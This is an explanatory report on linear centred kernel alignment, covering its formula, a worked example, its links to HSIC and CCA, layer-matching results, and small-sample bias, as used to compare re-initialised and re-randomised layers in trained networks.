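# Linear centred kernel alignment for comparing layer representations, and how well it tells re-initialised layers from re-randomised ones

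## Two ways of resetting a trained layer

Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two neural network layers arrange the same set of inputs. Researchers use it to compare different networks, or different versions of one network, without matching individual neurons. One way to test what the score captures is to damage a layer on purpose and check whether the score changes with the network's drop in accuracy. Resetting the layer to random weights is a controlled way to do this, and *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) tests linear CKA this way.

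### Layers, weights and outputs

A neural network is a chain of functions, each of them a layer. In the simplest case a layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The usual choice of function in the experiments below is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each number that comes out is the value of one neuron. A network $f$ with $L$ layers is then the composition

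$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}.$$

The layer output is a matrix of every neuron's value in one layer for every input fed through the chain. With $N$ inputs and $D$ neurons in the layer, the matrix has $N$ rows and $D$ columns. For example, ten thousand images passing through a layer of 512 neurons give a 10,000 by 512 matrix.

Before training, the standard practice is to draw the weights at random from a starting distribution, whose width usually depends on how many inputs each neuron has. Mason-Williams and colleagues, for instance, draw uniformly between $-\sqrt{k}$ and $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is one divided by the number of inputs. A first layer that takes the 784 pixels of a small image as input therefore starts with weights between $-1/28$ and $1/28$. Training then adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on the training examples.

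In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey measures of how alike two layer outputs are. The uses they list include studying how networks learn, seeing what extra width or depth changes, and checking whether a small network trained to imitate a large one does so. They distinguish representational similarity, which compares the layer outputs inside two networks, from functional similarity, which compares the networks' final answers. The two can disagree, because networks may give the same answers through quite different layer outputs, or different answers despite layer outputs that look similar. If the answers differ, though, the layer outputs must differ somewhere, unless the last layer accounts for the whole difference. A reset layer is a good case for studying how representational and functional similarity differ, because the experimenter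 knows exactly which layer changed and can measure the effect on the answers.

### The two resets

Layer $l$ has weights $\theta_l^0$ before training and $\theta_l^T$ after $T$ training steps, so the trained network has weights $(\theta_1^T, \dots, \theta_L^T)$. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) introduced two ways of replacing the weights of a single layer in the trained network.

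Re-initialisation gives the layer back the exact random weights it had before training:

$$(\theta_1^T, \dots, \theta_{l-1}^T,\; \theta_l^0,\; \theta_{l+1}^T, \dots, \theta_L^T).$$

Re-randomisation gives it newly drawn weights $\tilde\theta_l$ from the same starting distribution:

$$(\theta_1^T, \dots, \theta_{l-1}^T,\; \tilde\theta_l,\; \theta_{l+1}^T, \dots, \theta_L^T).$$

In both cases, all the other layers stay as trained, and the experimenter runs the network on test data without retraining it. Even a little further training would let the neighbouring layers adapt to the replacement, and the result would partly reflect how quickly the network recovers.

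Both $\theta_l^0$ and $\tilde\theta_l$ are drawn from the same distribution, independently of the training data, so no one could tell them apart from their values alone. But the other layers were trained alongside a layer that started at $\theta_l^0$, while $\tilde\theta_l$ played no part in training. Any difference in accuracy between the two resets must come from that shared history or from chance variation in the draws. Experimenters repeat the procedure to account for the latter.

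Re-initialising a layer requires a saved copy of its starting weights. Mason-Williams and colleagues had none for the pretrained image models and GPT-2 language models they tested, so they could only re-randomise those. To run both resets at a larger scale, they used Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights whose starting values are public. Zhang and colleagues also used copies saved during training to rewind layers to intermediate steps, but this report is concerned with rewinding to step zero.

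Zhang and colleagues call a layer robust if the network loses little or no performance when they reset it, and critical otherwise. Parts of their 2019 text use "ambient" instead of "robust". The label depends on the kind of reset, because the same layer can be robust to re-initialisation and critical under re-randomisation. There is no agreed threshold for "little" loss. In one analysis, Mason-Williams and colleagues count a layer as good if the network stays within 10% of its original test accuracy.

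### Which layers survive

The first experiment by Zhang and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives every value from the previous layer. The network had three layers of 256 neurons and a final layer with one output per digit. Re-randomising any one layer reduced accuracy to chance, roughly one digit in ten. Re-initialising the first layer also did serious harm, but each later layer could be returned to its starting weights with little loss of accuracy, even though those weights contain no information about digits.

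A network with five layers of 256 neurons behaved the same way. The layers above the first became more robust to re-initialisation as Zhang and colleagues made them wider. They suggest that in a wide network the bottom layer is enough for the task, and the rest act as random projections with non-linear functions in between. The same tendency was weaker on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes that is harder to classify than MNIST. A harder problem seems to need more trained layers.

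Results for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, were more varied. In the VGG family, where layers simply follow one another, many lower layers were critical under re-initialisation and the upper ones were robust. In ResNets, layers are grouped into residual blocks. Most blocks compute a correction and add it to their input, which a "skip connection" carries forward unchanged. Critical blocks were spread throughout the ResNets, but within each of a ResNet's several stages the pattern resembled that of a small VGG.

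Residual blocks that survived re-initialisation also tended to survive re-randomisation. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because the skip connection dominates, since a random correction does little harm if it is small relative to the block's input. Other researchers had earlier deleted whole residual blocks without much loss, which is consistent with this explanation. The final linear layer, which has no skip connection, was robust only to re-initialisation. Capacity again made a difference. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, many blocks of the relatively small ResNet18 were sensitive, while those of bigger ResNets were not.

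Re-initialising a robust layer can still reduce accuracy slightly. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR10, Zhang and colleagues report a test error of 8.40% with all weights as trained and 9.77% after re-initialisation, or about one additional mistake in every 73 images. Layers that are robust one at a time are generally not robust together. In the five-layer MNIST network, re-initialising everything above the first layer at once did clear damage, although about half the layers could be reset without such damage when every other layer was chosen. "Robust" therefore describes one layer in an otherwise trained network and does not mean "unnecessary".

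Later work found the same pattern. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) repeated the re-initialisation experiment on a ResNet18, resetting single convolutions where Zhang and colleagues had reset whole blocks. Resetting most of them made little difference, but one in the second stage was clearly critical. The results were similar when they changed the starting distribution or the training algorithm. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, the journal version by Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022) extended the evidence to transformers and language data.

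The plain fully connected network is the more useful of these cases for testing a similarity score, because its accuracy differs widely between the two resets of the same layer. Mason-Williams and colleagues chose a network of this type partly for that reason. With a residual block, the two resets often give nearly the same accuracy.

### Measures with and without data

An obvious guess is that robust layers are the ones that training barely changed. If $\theta_l^T$ is close to $\theta_l^0$, putting $\theta_l^0$ back should not matter much. Zhang and colleagues checked this with two distances. One was the typical change per weight,

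$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w_i^T - w_i^0\right)^2},$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_m$ are the weights of the layer, and the other was the largest change in any single weight. In the fully connected networks neither distance had an obvious relation to robustness. In a VGG16 on CIFAR10 the typical change did line up with it, since the robust upper layers had moved less, but some individual weights in those same layers had moved a long way. In a ResNet50 the link was weak, and it became murkier still with two common training aids, weight decay and batch normalisation, switched on.

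So the guess is right for some networks but wrong for the simplest one. This is consistent with the journal abstract, which says only that robust layers in many cases "hardly change throughout training". Chatterji and colleagues tested two related quantities, and neither distinguished critical from non-critical parts of their ResNet18. The first was the operator norm of the change, which is the most that the difference between trained and starting weights can stretch an input. The second was the spectrum of the weights, which is the full set of such stretching factors for a weight matrix.

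All of these measures are data-free, meaning they can be calculated from the weights alone, without running the network. This makes them useful in the common situation where someone has downloaded a trained network without its training or test data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) address this situation in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*. They examined hundreds of public models and found that measures based on the size of the weights correlated well with reported accuracy among well-trained models, but often could not tell well-trained models from poorly trained ones. They also studied measures that fit a power law to the weight spectrum. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports a stronger result for data-free measures. Its predictors, trained on 120,000 small convolutional networks, used simple statistics of the weights to rank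 networks by accuracy with an $R^2$ above 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

Weights carry information about accuracy, but ranking whole trained networks is a different task from judging one reset layer. In a large layer, two draws from the same distribution have nearly the same average size, spread and spectrum. A summary built from such statistics will therefore give about the same value for $\theta_l^0$ as for $\tilde\theta_l$, even though the network's accuracy may be 95% with one and 10% with the other. Mason-Williams and colleagues found this problem when they reset each layer of 100 trained MNIST networks and calculated $\alpha$, the exponent of the power law that best fits a layer's spectrum. Its rank correlation with test accuracy averaged −0.053, effectively zero, and six other data-free measures did no better. A data-free measure that related a layer's weights to those of its neighbours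 might still pick up the shared history that single-layer statistics miss.

Data-based measures instead look at what a layer does with actual inputs. They include linear CKA, which compares two layer outputs; Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats layer outputs as probability distributions and measures how far apart they are; and activation disagreement, which counts how often a neuron is active in one version of the layer and inactive in the other. In an early attempt, Chatterji and colleagues used CKA to compare a trained ResNet18 with the same network after resetting part of it. The two networks remained similar when the part was non-critical, but similarity fell gradually when it was critical. The researchers also proposed a data-based measure called "module criticality", which is low when one can move a layer's weights most of the way back to their initial values, and add noise, before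 training error exceeds a chosen limit.

It is tempting to ask simply whether a measure "works" on reset layers. That runs together three questions with different answers:

1. Does the measure separate the two kinds of reset, giving different values to a re-initialised layer and a re-randomised one?
2. Does it separate robust layers from critical ones when the kind of reset is the same?
3. Does it predict how much accuracy remains?

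In the small MNIST network, a score that rated every re-initialised layer as close to the original and every re-randomised layer as far from it would separate the two resets perfectly, but would miss that the first layer is critical under re-initialisation. Another score might sort robust from critical layers with a well-placed threshold, yet fail to distinguish a network that has lost thirty points of accuracy from one that has lost eighty. Correlations need particular care. If re-initialised layers form a cluster with high similarity and accuracy, and re-randomised layers form one with low similarity and accuracy, the correlation across all layers will be high even for a score that orders the layers within each cluster no better than chance.

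## Calculating linear CKA

An experimenter scores a reset layer by running the same inputs through the network twice, once with the trained layer and once with the reset one, and recording that layer's output each time. Linear CKA turns the two output matrices into one number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and Mason-Williams and colleagues use their definition in the reset test.

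### From two layer outputs to one number

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two layer outputs. Their $N$ rows must be in the same order, so that row 7 of both matrices comes from the same image. $X$ has $D_X$ columns and $Y$ has $D_Y$. These can differ, so researchers can compare layers of different widths, but for a reset layer they are always equal.

The first step is to centre each column by subtracting the neuron's average over all the inputs from each of its values. This leaves only the neuron's variation across inputs.

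The next step is to compute the cross-product $Y^\top X$, where $\top$ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The result has one entry for each pairing of a neuron from $Y$ with a neuron from $X$. Each entry is the sum, over all $N$ inputs, of the product of the two neurons' values. It is large and positive if the two neurons tend to be high on the same inputs, large and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low, and close to zero if they have no linear relation. Dividing an entry by $N-1$ would give the covariance of the two neurons.

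Squaring every entry in the table and adding the squares gives a single number, $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$. Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Every pair of neurons contributes to this number, so we don't have to match neurons in one layer output with neurons in the other.

This sum still depends on how large the values are. Doubling everything in $X$ would quadruple it, although the layer would arrange the inputs in just the same way. Linear CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the corresponding quantities for each layer output paired with itself:

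$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Here $X^\top X$ is the table of cross-products among the neurons of $X$, and $Y^\top Y$ is the same for $Y$. If $Y$ equals $X$, the numerator and denominator are equal and the score is 1. If a layer responds identically to every input, centring turns its output into zeros and the score does not exist, because the denominator is zero. In Python, using NumPy's `norm` function, the whole calculation takes three lines:

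```python
X = X - X.mean(axis=0)
Y = Y - Y.mean(axis=0)
cka = norm(Y.T @ X)**2 / (norm(X.T @ X) * norm(Y.T @ Y))
```

The score cannot be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares, and it cannot exceed 1 because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also keeps an ordinary correlation between −1 and 1. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) lists further properties of an older statistic with the same formula. The score is zero only if no neuron in one layer output is correlated with any neuron in the other. When each layer has a single neuron, the score equals the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 and a correlation of −1 gives a score of 1.

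The score means little without centring. Take two layers of one neuron each, with values (11, 11, 9, 9) and (11, 9, 11, 9) on the same four inputs. The neurons are uncorrelated, and linear CKA is 0. Without centring, the same formula gives $400^2/404^2$, or 0.98, because all the values are near 10. ReLU neurons are prone to this problem because their values are never negative, so their averages are nearly always above zero.

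### A worked example

Suppose a trained layer has two neurons and produces the following output on four inputs:

$$O=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\\-2&1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both columns already average zero. The first neuron separates the first two inputs from the last two. The second, whose values are half as large, separates inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4. Now consider three altered copies:

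$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\\-2&-1\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
B=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-1&2\\1&-2\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad
C=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\4&-2\\-4&2\\-4&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Copy $A$ exchanges the second entries of the last two rows, copy $B$ exchanges the two neurons, and copy $C$ doubles every value.

The original's own cross-product is

$$O^\top O=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},$$

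whose squared entries add up to 272, so $\lVert O^\top O\rVert_F=\sqrt{272}$. Copy $A$ has the same cross-product with itself. Between $A$ and $O$, the first neurons are identical and contribute 16. The second neurons agree on inputs 1 and 2 and have opposite signs on inputs 3 and 4, so their products cancel:

$$A^\top O=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(O,A)=\frac{256}{\sqrt{272}\,\sqrt{272}}=\frac{256}{272}\approx 0.94.$$

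For copy $B$, the entries 16 and 4 reappear in different places in the table. Their squares still add up to 272, and the score is 1. For copy $C$, the numerator and denominator are both 1,088, so the score is again 1.

So linear CKA is unaffected by the neurons in $B$ changing places, whereas a measure that compares the copies neuron by neuron would not rate $B$ as perfect. In copy $A$, one of the two neurons has lost all correlation with its original, yet the score has fallen by only 0.06. Writing the formula in terms of how much each pattern in the data varies shows why.

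### Gram matrices and earlier versions of the score

The numerator can also come from comparing inputs instead of neurons. For centred layer outputs,

$$\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2=\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $XX^\top$ is the Gram matrix of $X$, the table of dot products between every pair of inputs as that layer represents them. A large positive entry means that the layer treats two inputs alike, and a large negative one means that it places them on opposite sides of the average. The Gram matrices of $O$ and $A$ are

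$$OO^\top=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-3&-5\\3&5&-5&-3\\-3&-5&5&3\\-5&-3&3&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad
AA^\top=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-5&-3\\3&5&-3&-5\\-5&-3&5&3\\-3&-5&3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying matching entries and adding the sixteen products gives 256, as before. If we read each table as one list of numbers, linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A cosine of 0.94 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees. Both layer outputs group inputs 1 and 2 together and inputs 3 and 4 together, but they differ in whether input 1 is further from input 3 or from input 4.

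Gram matrices and cross-products give the same CKA score but need different amounts of memory. With 10,000 test images and a layer of 512 neurons, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries and a cross-product has about 262,000. *SOTAlign* (2026), a paper on matching image and language models, uses the smaller form to save memory. The Gram matrix is smaller when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs.

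Statisticians have known the formula for linear CKA since the 1970s as the RV coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of variables agree about the same items. For example, Josse and Holmes mention using it to compare tasters' descriptions of products such as wines with chemical measurements of them. They also observe that the machine learning literature on related coefficients seems to have overlooked the RV coefficient. Kornblith and colleagues do acknowledge it, along with an earlier equivalent from psychology, Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951.

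The name "kernel alignment" comes from work on choosing kernels for classification. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and the dot product is the simplest case. *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, 2001) scored each candidate kernel by the cosine between its Gram matrix and an ideal one, in which two inputs score +1 if they have the same label and −1 otherwise. It did not centre the matrices.

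Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, added centring to kernel alignment. In one example, each class's inputs all sit at a single point, different for each of the two classes, so the classes are trivial to tell apart. Centred alignment between a suitable kernel and the labels is 1 whatever the proportions of the classes, but uncentred alignment falls to 0.71 when the classes are equally common. They also measured the correlation between a kernel's alignment and the accuracy of predictors built from it on five data sets. The correlation was at least 0.94 on all five with centring, but −0.45 on one of them without it, meaning that kernels with higher uncentred alignment tended to perform worse there.

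### The link to statistical dependence

Linear CKA is also a normalised form of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, proposed for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. If $K$ and $L$ are the Gram matrices of two layer outputs before centring, the usual estimate is

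$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

$I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of $N$ ones. Multiplying a layer output by $H$ subtracts each column's mean, so $H$ does the centring here. Dividing by the HSIC of each Gram matrix with itself gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

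In the example, HSIC is $256/9$ between $O$ and $A$ and $272/9$ for either with itself, so the factor of $1/9$ cancels and CKA is $256/272$. This estimate of HSIC can inflate the CKA score when there are few inputs, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator.

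Writing the score this way makes clear what the word "linear" contributes. HSIC accepts other kernels, and for some of them a true value of zero implies that the two sets of variables are independent. With dot products, zero means only that there is no linear relation. A common alternative is the RBF kernel, which scores two inputs by how close together they are:

$$k(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

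The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a small $\sigma$ makes the score depend mostly on which inputs are near neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. They found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, so they defaulted to the linear kernel, which has no width to choose.

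### Weighting by variance

The last form explains the high score of copy $A$. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, breaks a centred layer output into a set of patterns across the inputs. Each pattern is a list of $N$ numbers, one per input, scaled to length 1, and the patterns are at right angles to each other. Each has a weight, proportional to the amount of the layer's variance that lies along it. These patterns are the layer's principal directions. If $X$ has directions $\mathbf{p}_i$ with weights $a_i$, and $Y$ has directions $\mathbf{q}_j$ with weights $b_j$, then

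$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,(\mathbf{p}_i^\top\mathbf{q}_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\;\sum_j b_j^2}}.$$

The square of the dot product $\mathbf{p}_i^\top\mathbf{q}_j$ is the squared overlap of a direction in $X$ with a direction in $Y$. It is 1 if the two patterns are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

The principal directions of $O$ are $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$ with weight 16 and $(1,-1,1,-1)/2$ with weight 4. Copy $A$ has the same first direction, but its second is $(1,-1,-1,1)/2$, which has no overlap with either direction of $O$. Only the first pair adds to the numerator, contributing $16\times16=256$. A matching second pair would have added $4\times4=16$. The second direction therefore carries a fifth of the layer's variance but accounts for only about 6% of the possible score. Because the formula multiplies the variance in one layer output by the variance in the other, large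 directions affect the score by more than their share of the variance.

Removing the weights gives a measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of neurons in one layer output that correlate most strongly with linear combinations of neurons in the other. For layers of equal width without redundant neurons, the mean of the squared correlations is the sum of the squared overlaps divided by the number of neurons. For $O$ and $A$ that is $(1+0)/2=0.5$. CCA counts both directions equally, so losing one halves the score.

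### What leaves the score unchanged

Linear CKA depends on a layer output only through its centred Gram matrix, up to an overall factor. Any change to the neurons that preserves the dot products between inputs must therefore preserve the score. Rotation is such a change. If $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects without stretching, then $QQ^\top=I$ and

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top=XQQ^\top X^\top=XX^\top.$$

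Reordering the neurons, as in copy $B$, is a special case. Another is replacing the two neurons of $O$ with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. Each new neuron mixes both old ones, but the score is still 1. Multiplying the whole layer output by a constant doesn't change the score either, because the constant cancels, and centring removes any fixed amount added to a neuron's values.

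A general invertible linear map can alter the score. Such a map replaces the neurons with weighted mixtures of them in a way that another linear map could undo, so no information disappears. Doubling only the second neuron of $O$ is an example. It raises that direction's weight from 4 to 16 and brings linear CKA down to 0.86. Even including the second neuron twice lowers the score, to 0.98. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives the general rule that scaling or duplicating features changes how much each direction contributes. CCA ignores all these changes:

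| Change to $O$ | Linear CKA | Mean squared canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy $A$: exchange two entries of the second neuron | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Copy $B$: exchange the neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Copy $C$: double both neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Double the second neuron only | 0.86 | 1 |

The two measures rank copy $A$ and the doubled neuron in opposite orders. The better order depends on which differences we want a similarity score to ignore.

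There is a reasonable argument for making CCA invariant to invertible linear transformations. Suppose we multiply a layer's output $X$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and replace the next layer's weights $W$ with $M^{-1}W$. The next layer then computes $XMM^{-1}W=XW$, so the network's output is unchanged, and arguably a similarity score should be unchanged too. Kornblith and colleagues credit this argument to earlier work by Raghu and colleagues. It relies on the next layer's weights changing to compensate, which does not happen in a reset test because all the other layers keep their trained weights. In that test, even swapping two neurons can make the network perform worse.

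Kornblith and colleagues reject full linear invariance for several reasons, of which the most decisive is a short theorem. Suppose a similarity score never changes when one applies an invertible linear map to a layer output. Then it gives the same value to every layer output that has at least as many neurons as inputs, provided that the rows are linearly independent. The proof constructs a map from one such output to another. Let $X$ and $Y$ both have $N$ rows and $D\geq N$ columns. Adding $D-N$ suitable extra rows to each makes them square and invertible:

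$$X'=\begin{pmatrix}X\\K_X\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y'=\begin{pmatrix}Y\\K_Y\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now let $M=X'^{-1}Y'$. Then $X'M=Y'$, and the top $N$ rows of this equation say that $XM=Y$. The map $M$ is invertible, so by assumption the score cannot tell $X$ from $XM$, which is $Y$. (Centred columns sum to zero, which makes the rows dependent, but the same reasoning works with $N-1$ in place of $N$.)

With 500 images and a layer of 512 neurons, CCA could rate a trained layer and a re-randomised one as identical, however much accuracy the network had lost. This is a serious problem for convolutional networks, whose layers can have more neurons than there are training examples. It matters less for the network that Mason-Williams and colleagues studied most closely, which has 512 neurons per layer, because they used 10,000 test images. The theorem rules out CCA as a general tool but does not show that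 linear CKA is the right replacement.

Another reason is that training by small steps learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching some directions and shrinking others changes what a network learns. Networks also tend to share the directions in which their activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR10 from different starting weights had similar leading principal directions, and that what the networks shared lay mostly in those directions. In the 64-neuron layer before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A fully invariant score would not distinguish two networks that shared only their largest directions from two that shared only their smallest.

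They also give two reasons for ignoring rotation. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a score that compares separately trained networks has to ignore it. And if the starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as a Gaussian, applying a fixed rotation to a layer's values does not change the range of paths training may take. This second argument is weaker for the MNIST networks in the reset test, because their starting weights came from a uniform distribution, which lacks that symmetry.

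A score that is unchanged by rotations and by rescaling individual neurons is also unchanged by every invertible linear map, so the theorem applies to it. This is because any invertible linear map is equivalent to a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis and another rotation.

### The layer-matching check

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a practical check for similarity measures. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their starting weights, the fourth layer of the first, for example, should be more similar to the fourth layer of the second than to any other layer of the second. They trained ten small convolutional networks, each with ten layers, on CIFAR10 and counted how often each measure picked the corresponding layer, excluding the output layer.

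They also trained ten Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to translate English into German, and repeated the check on them. The part of each network that processes the English sentence has 12 sublayers, and they recorded values at four points in each. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, with the range over the four points for the Transformers. SVCCA and PWCCA are versions of CCA. SVCCA first discards the directions in which a layer's output varies least, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that are most important to the layer's output. Linear regression measures how much of one layer's output a linear combination of the other's can reproduce.

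| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ at 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ at 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC, without normalisation | 22.2 | not reported |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
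| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA did much better than CCA and its variants, which did little or no better than chance. Guessing among nine layers would be right about 11% of the time. The theorem does not explain this failure, because no layer has more than about 16,000 neurons and the researchers calculated similarity on the 50,000 training images. Linear HSIC is the numerator of linear CKA, apart from a constant, so its low accuracy shows how much the normalisation contributes. Without the denominator, a layer with large values can look like the best match for nearly every other layer.

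The Transformer results are much less favourable to linear CKA. Every measure did far better than the 8% expected from guessing, and Kornblith and colleagues conclude that all of them passed. But ordinary CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four points, once by more than 20 percentage points, and the researchers rate it and RBF CKA as slightly better than the rest. Linear CKA's reputation for finding corresponding layers therefore rests mainly on results from convolutional networks.

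Later papers reproduced the basic result on other models. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that CKA, averaged over five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10, matched every layer to its counterpart. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compares two copies of the language model BERT that differ only in their random seed. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the two copies' seventh layers than between the first copy's seventh layer and any of its other layers. CKA distinguished the second copy's seventh layer from the first copy's fourth and tenth layers.

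A high score is still weak evidence that two networks work in the same way. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether the similarity measures that neuroscientists use to compare artificial networks with brains could identify the right model if it were among the candidates. They replaced the brain with an artificial network of known design and compared it with six candidate architectures. Linear CKA always ranked the correct architecture first, whereas linear regression sometimes ranked a wrong one first. But some wrong architectures had CKA scores close to that of the right one, even in one case where the right candidate had the same weights as the target. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses linear CKA to describe the overall geometry of a layer output, and cautions against taking it as a direct sign that two models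 can do the same tasks.

Layer matching also differs from the reset test in that it compares only networks that work well, so it cannot show whether the score falls when accuracy does. Kornblith and colleagues came closest to testing this when they found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks than between two trained ones. But every layer of an untrained network has random weights, so a low score at one layer may partly reflect the random layers before it. A re-initialised layer in an otherwise trained network receives the same input as its trained version did.

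## Choosing the inputs and the estimator

The linear CKA score for two layers depends partly on how many inputs the experimenter runs, which inputs they choose, where in each layer they record values, and how they estimate the score from a limited sample. The number of inputs matters most, because two unrelated layers can get a high score when there are too few inputs.

### Why too few inputs inflate the score

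Suppose every entry of the $N$ by $D$ matrices $X$ and $Y$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The two layer outputs are then unrelated, so the score should be close to zero.

A diagonal entry of the Gram matrix $XX^\top$ is an input's dot product with itself. It is a sum of $D$ squares, so it is close to $D$. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of $D$ products of unrelated numbers. It averages zero, and its square averages $D$. The numerator of linear CKA multiplies matching entries of the two Gram matrices. The off-diagonal products roughly cancel, but the $N$ diagonal products contribute about $D^2$ each. The denominator contains the same diagonal terms plus about $N^2$ off-diagonal squares of size $D$, which gives

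$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{ND^2}{ND^2+N^2D}=\frac{D}{D+N}.$$

The diagonal entries of the similarity matrices compare each input with itself. Every input resembles itself in every layer, so these entries raise the score whether or not the two layers agree. With 512 neurons each, two unrelated layers score about 0.67 on 256 inputs and 0.05 on 10,000.

Layers that do have something in common get inflated scores too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* considers pairs of layers that share part of their noise, and proves that for a fixed number of inputs the score tends to 1 as the layers get wider, whatever its true value. At a finite width, a true score of $s$ in this model comes out as roughly $(Ns+D)/(N+D)$. For 512 neurons:

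| Inputs | Score when the true value is 0 | Score when the true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

With 256 inputs, scores that should span 0 to 1 are compressed into the top third of that range, so a real difference between a re-initialised layer and a re-randomised one would appear a third of its true size. Keeping the chance score below 0.05 requires about 19 inputs per neuron, roughly the ratio Mason-Williams and colleagues had for their MNIST networks.

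These figures are close to a worst case, because a few directions usually account for most of the variance in real layers. For such layers, the same calculation holds with $D$ replaced by an effective number of directions, $(\sum_i a_i)^2/\sum_i a_i^2$, where the $a_i$ are the weights of the principal directions. This number equals $D$ if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if one of them dominates. A layer of 512 neurons with ten effective directions would have a chance score of 0.04 on 256 inputs. The width of a layer therefore sets a rough upper limit on the inflation, but the actual amount has to be estimated from the data.

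Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem on random matrices and brain recordings. They compared a 1,024 by 1,024 random matrix with others that had 1,024 rows and 10 to 250,000 columns, and the score rose with the number of columns. An approximation they quote for layers of unequal width gives a score of about 0.07 for the narrowest matrix and 0.71 for the widest.

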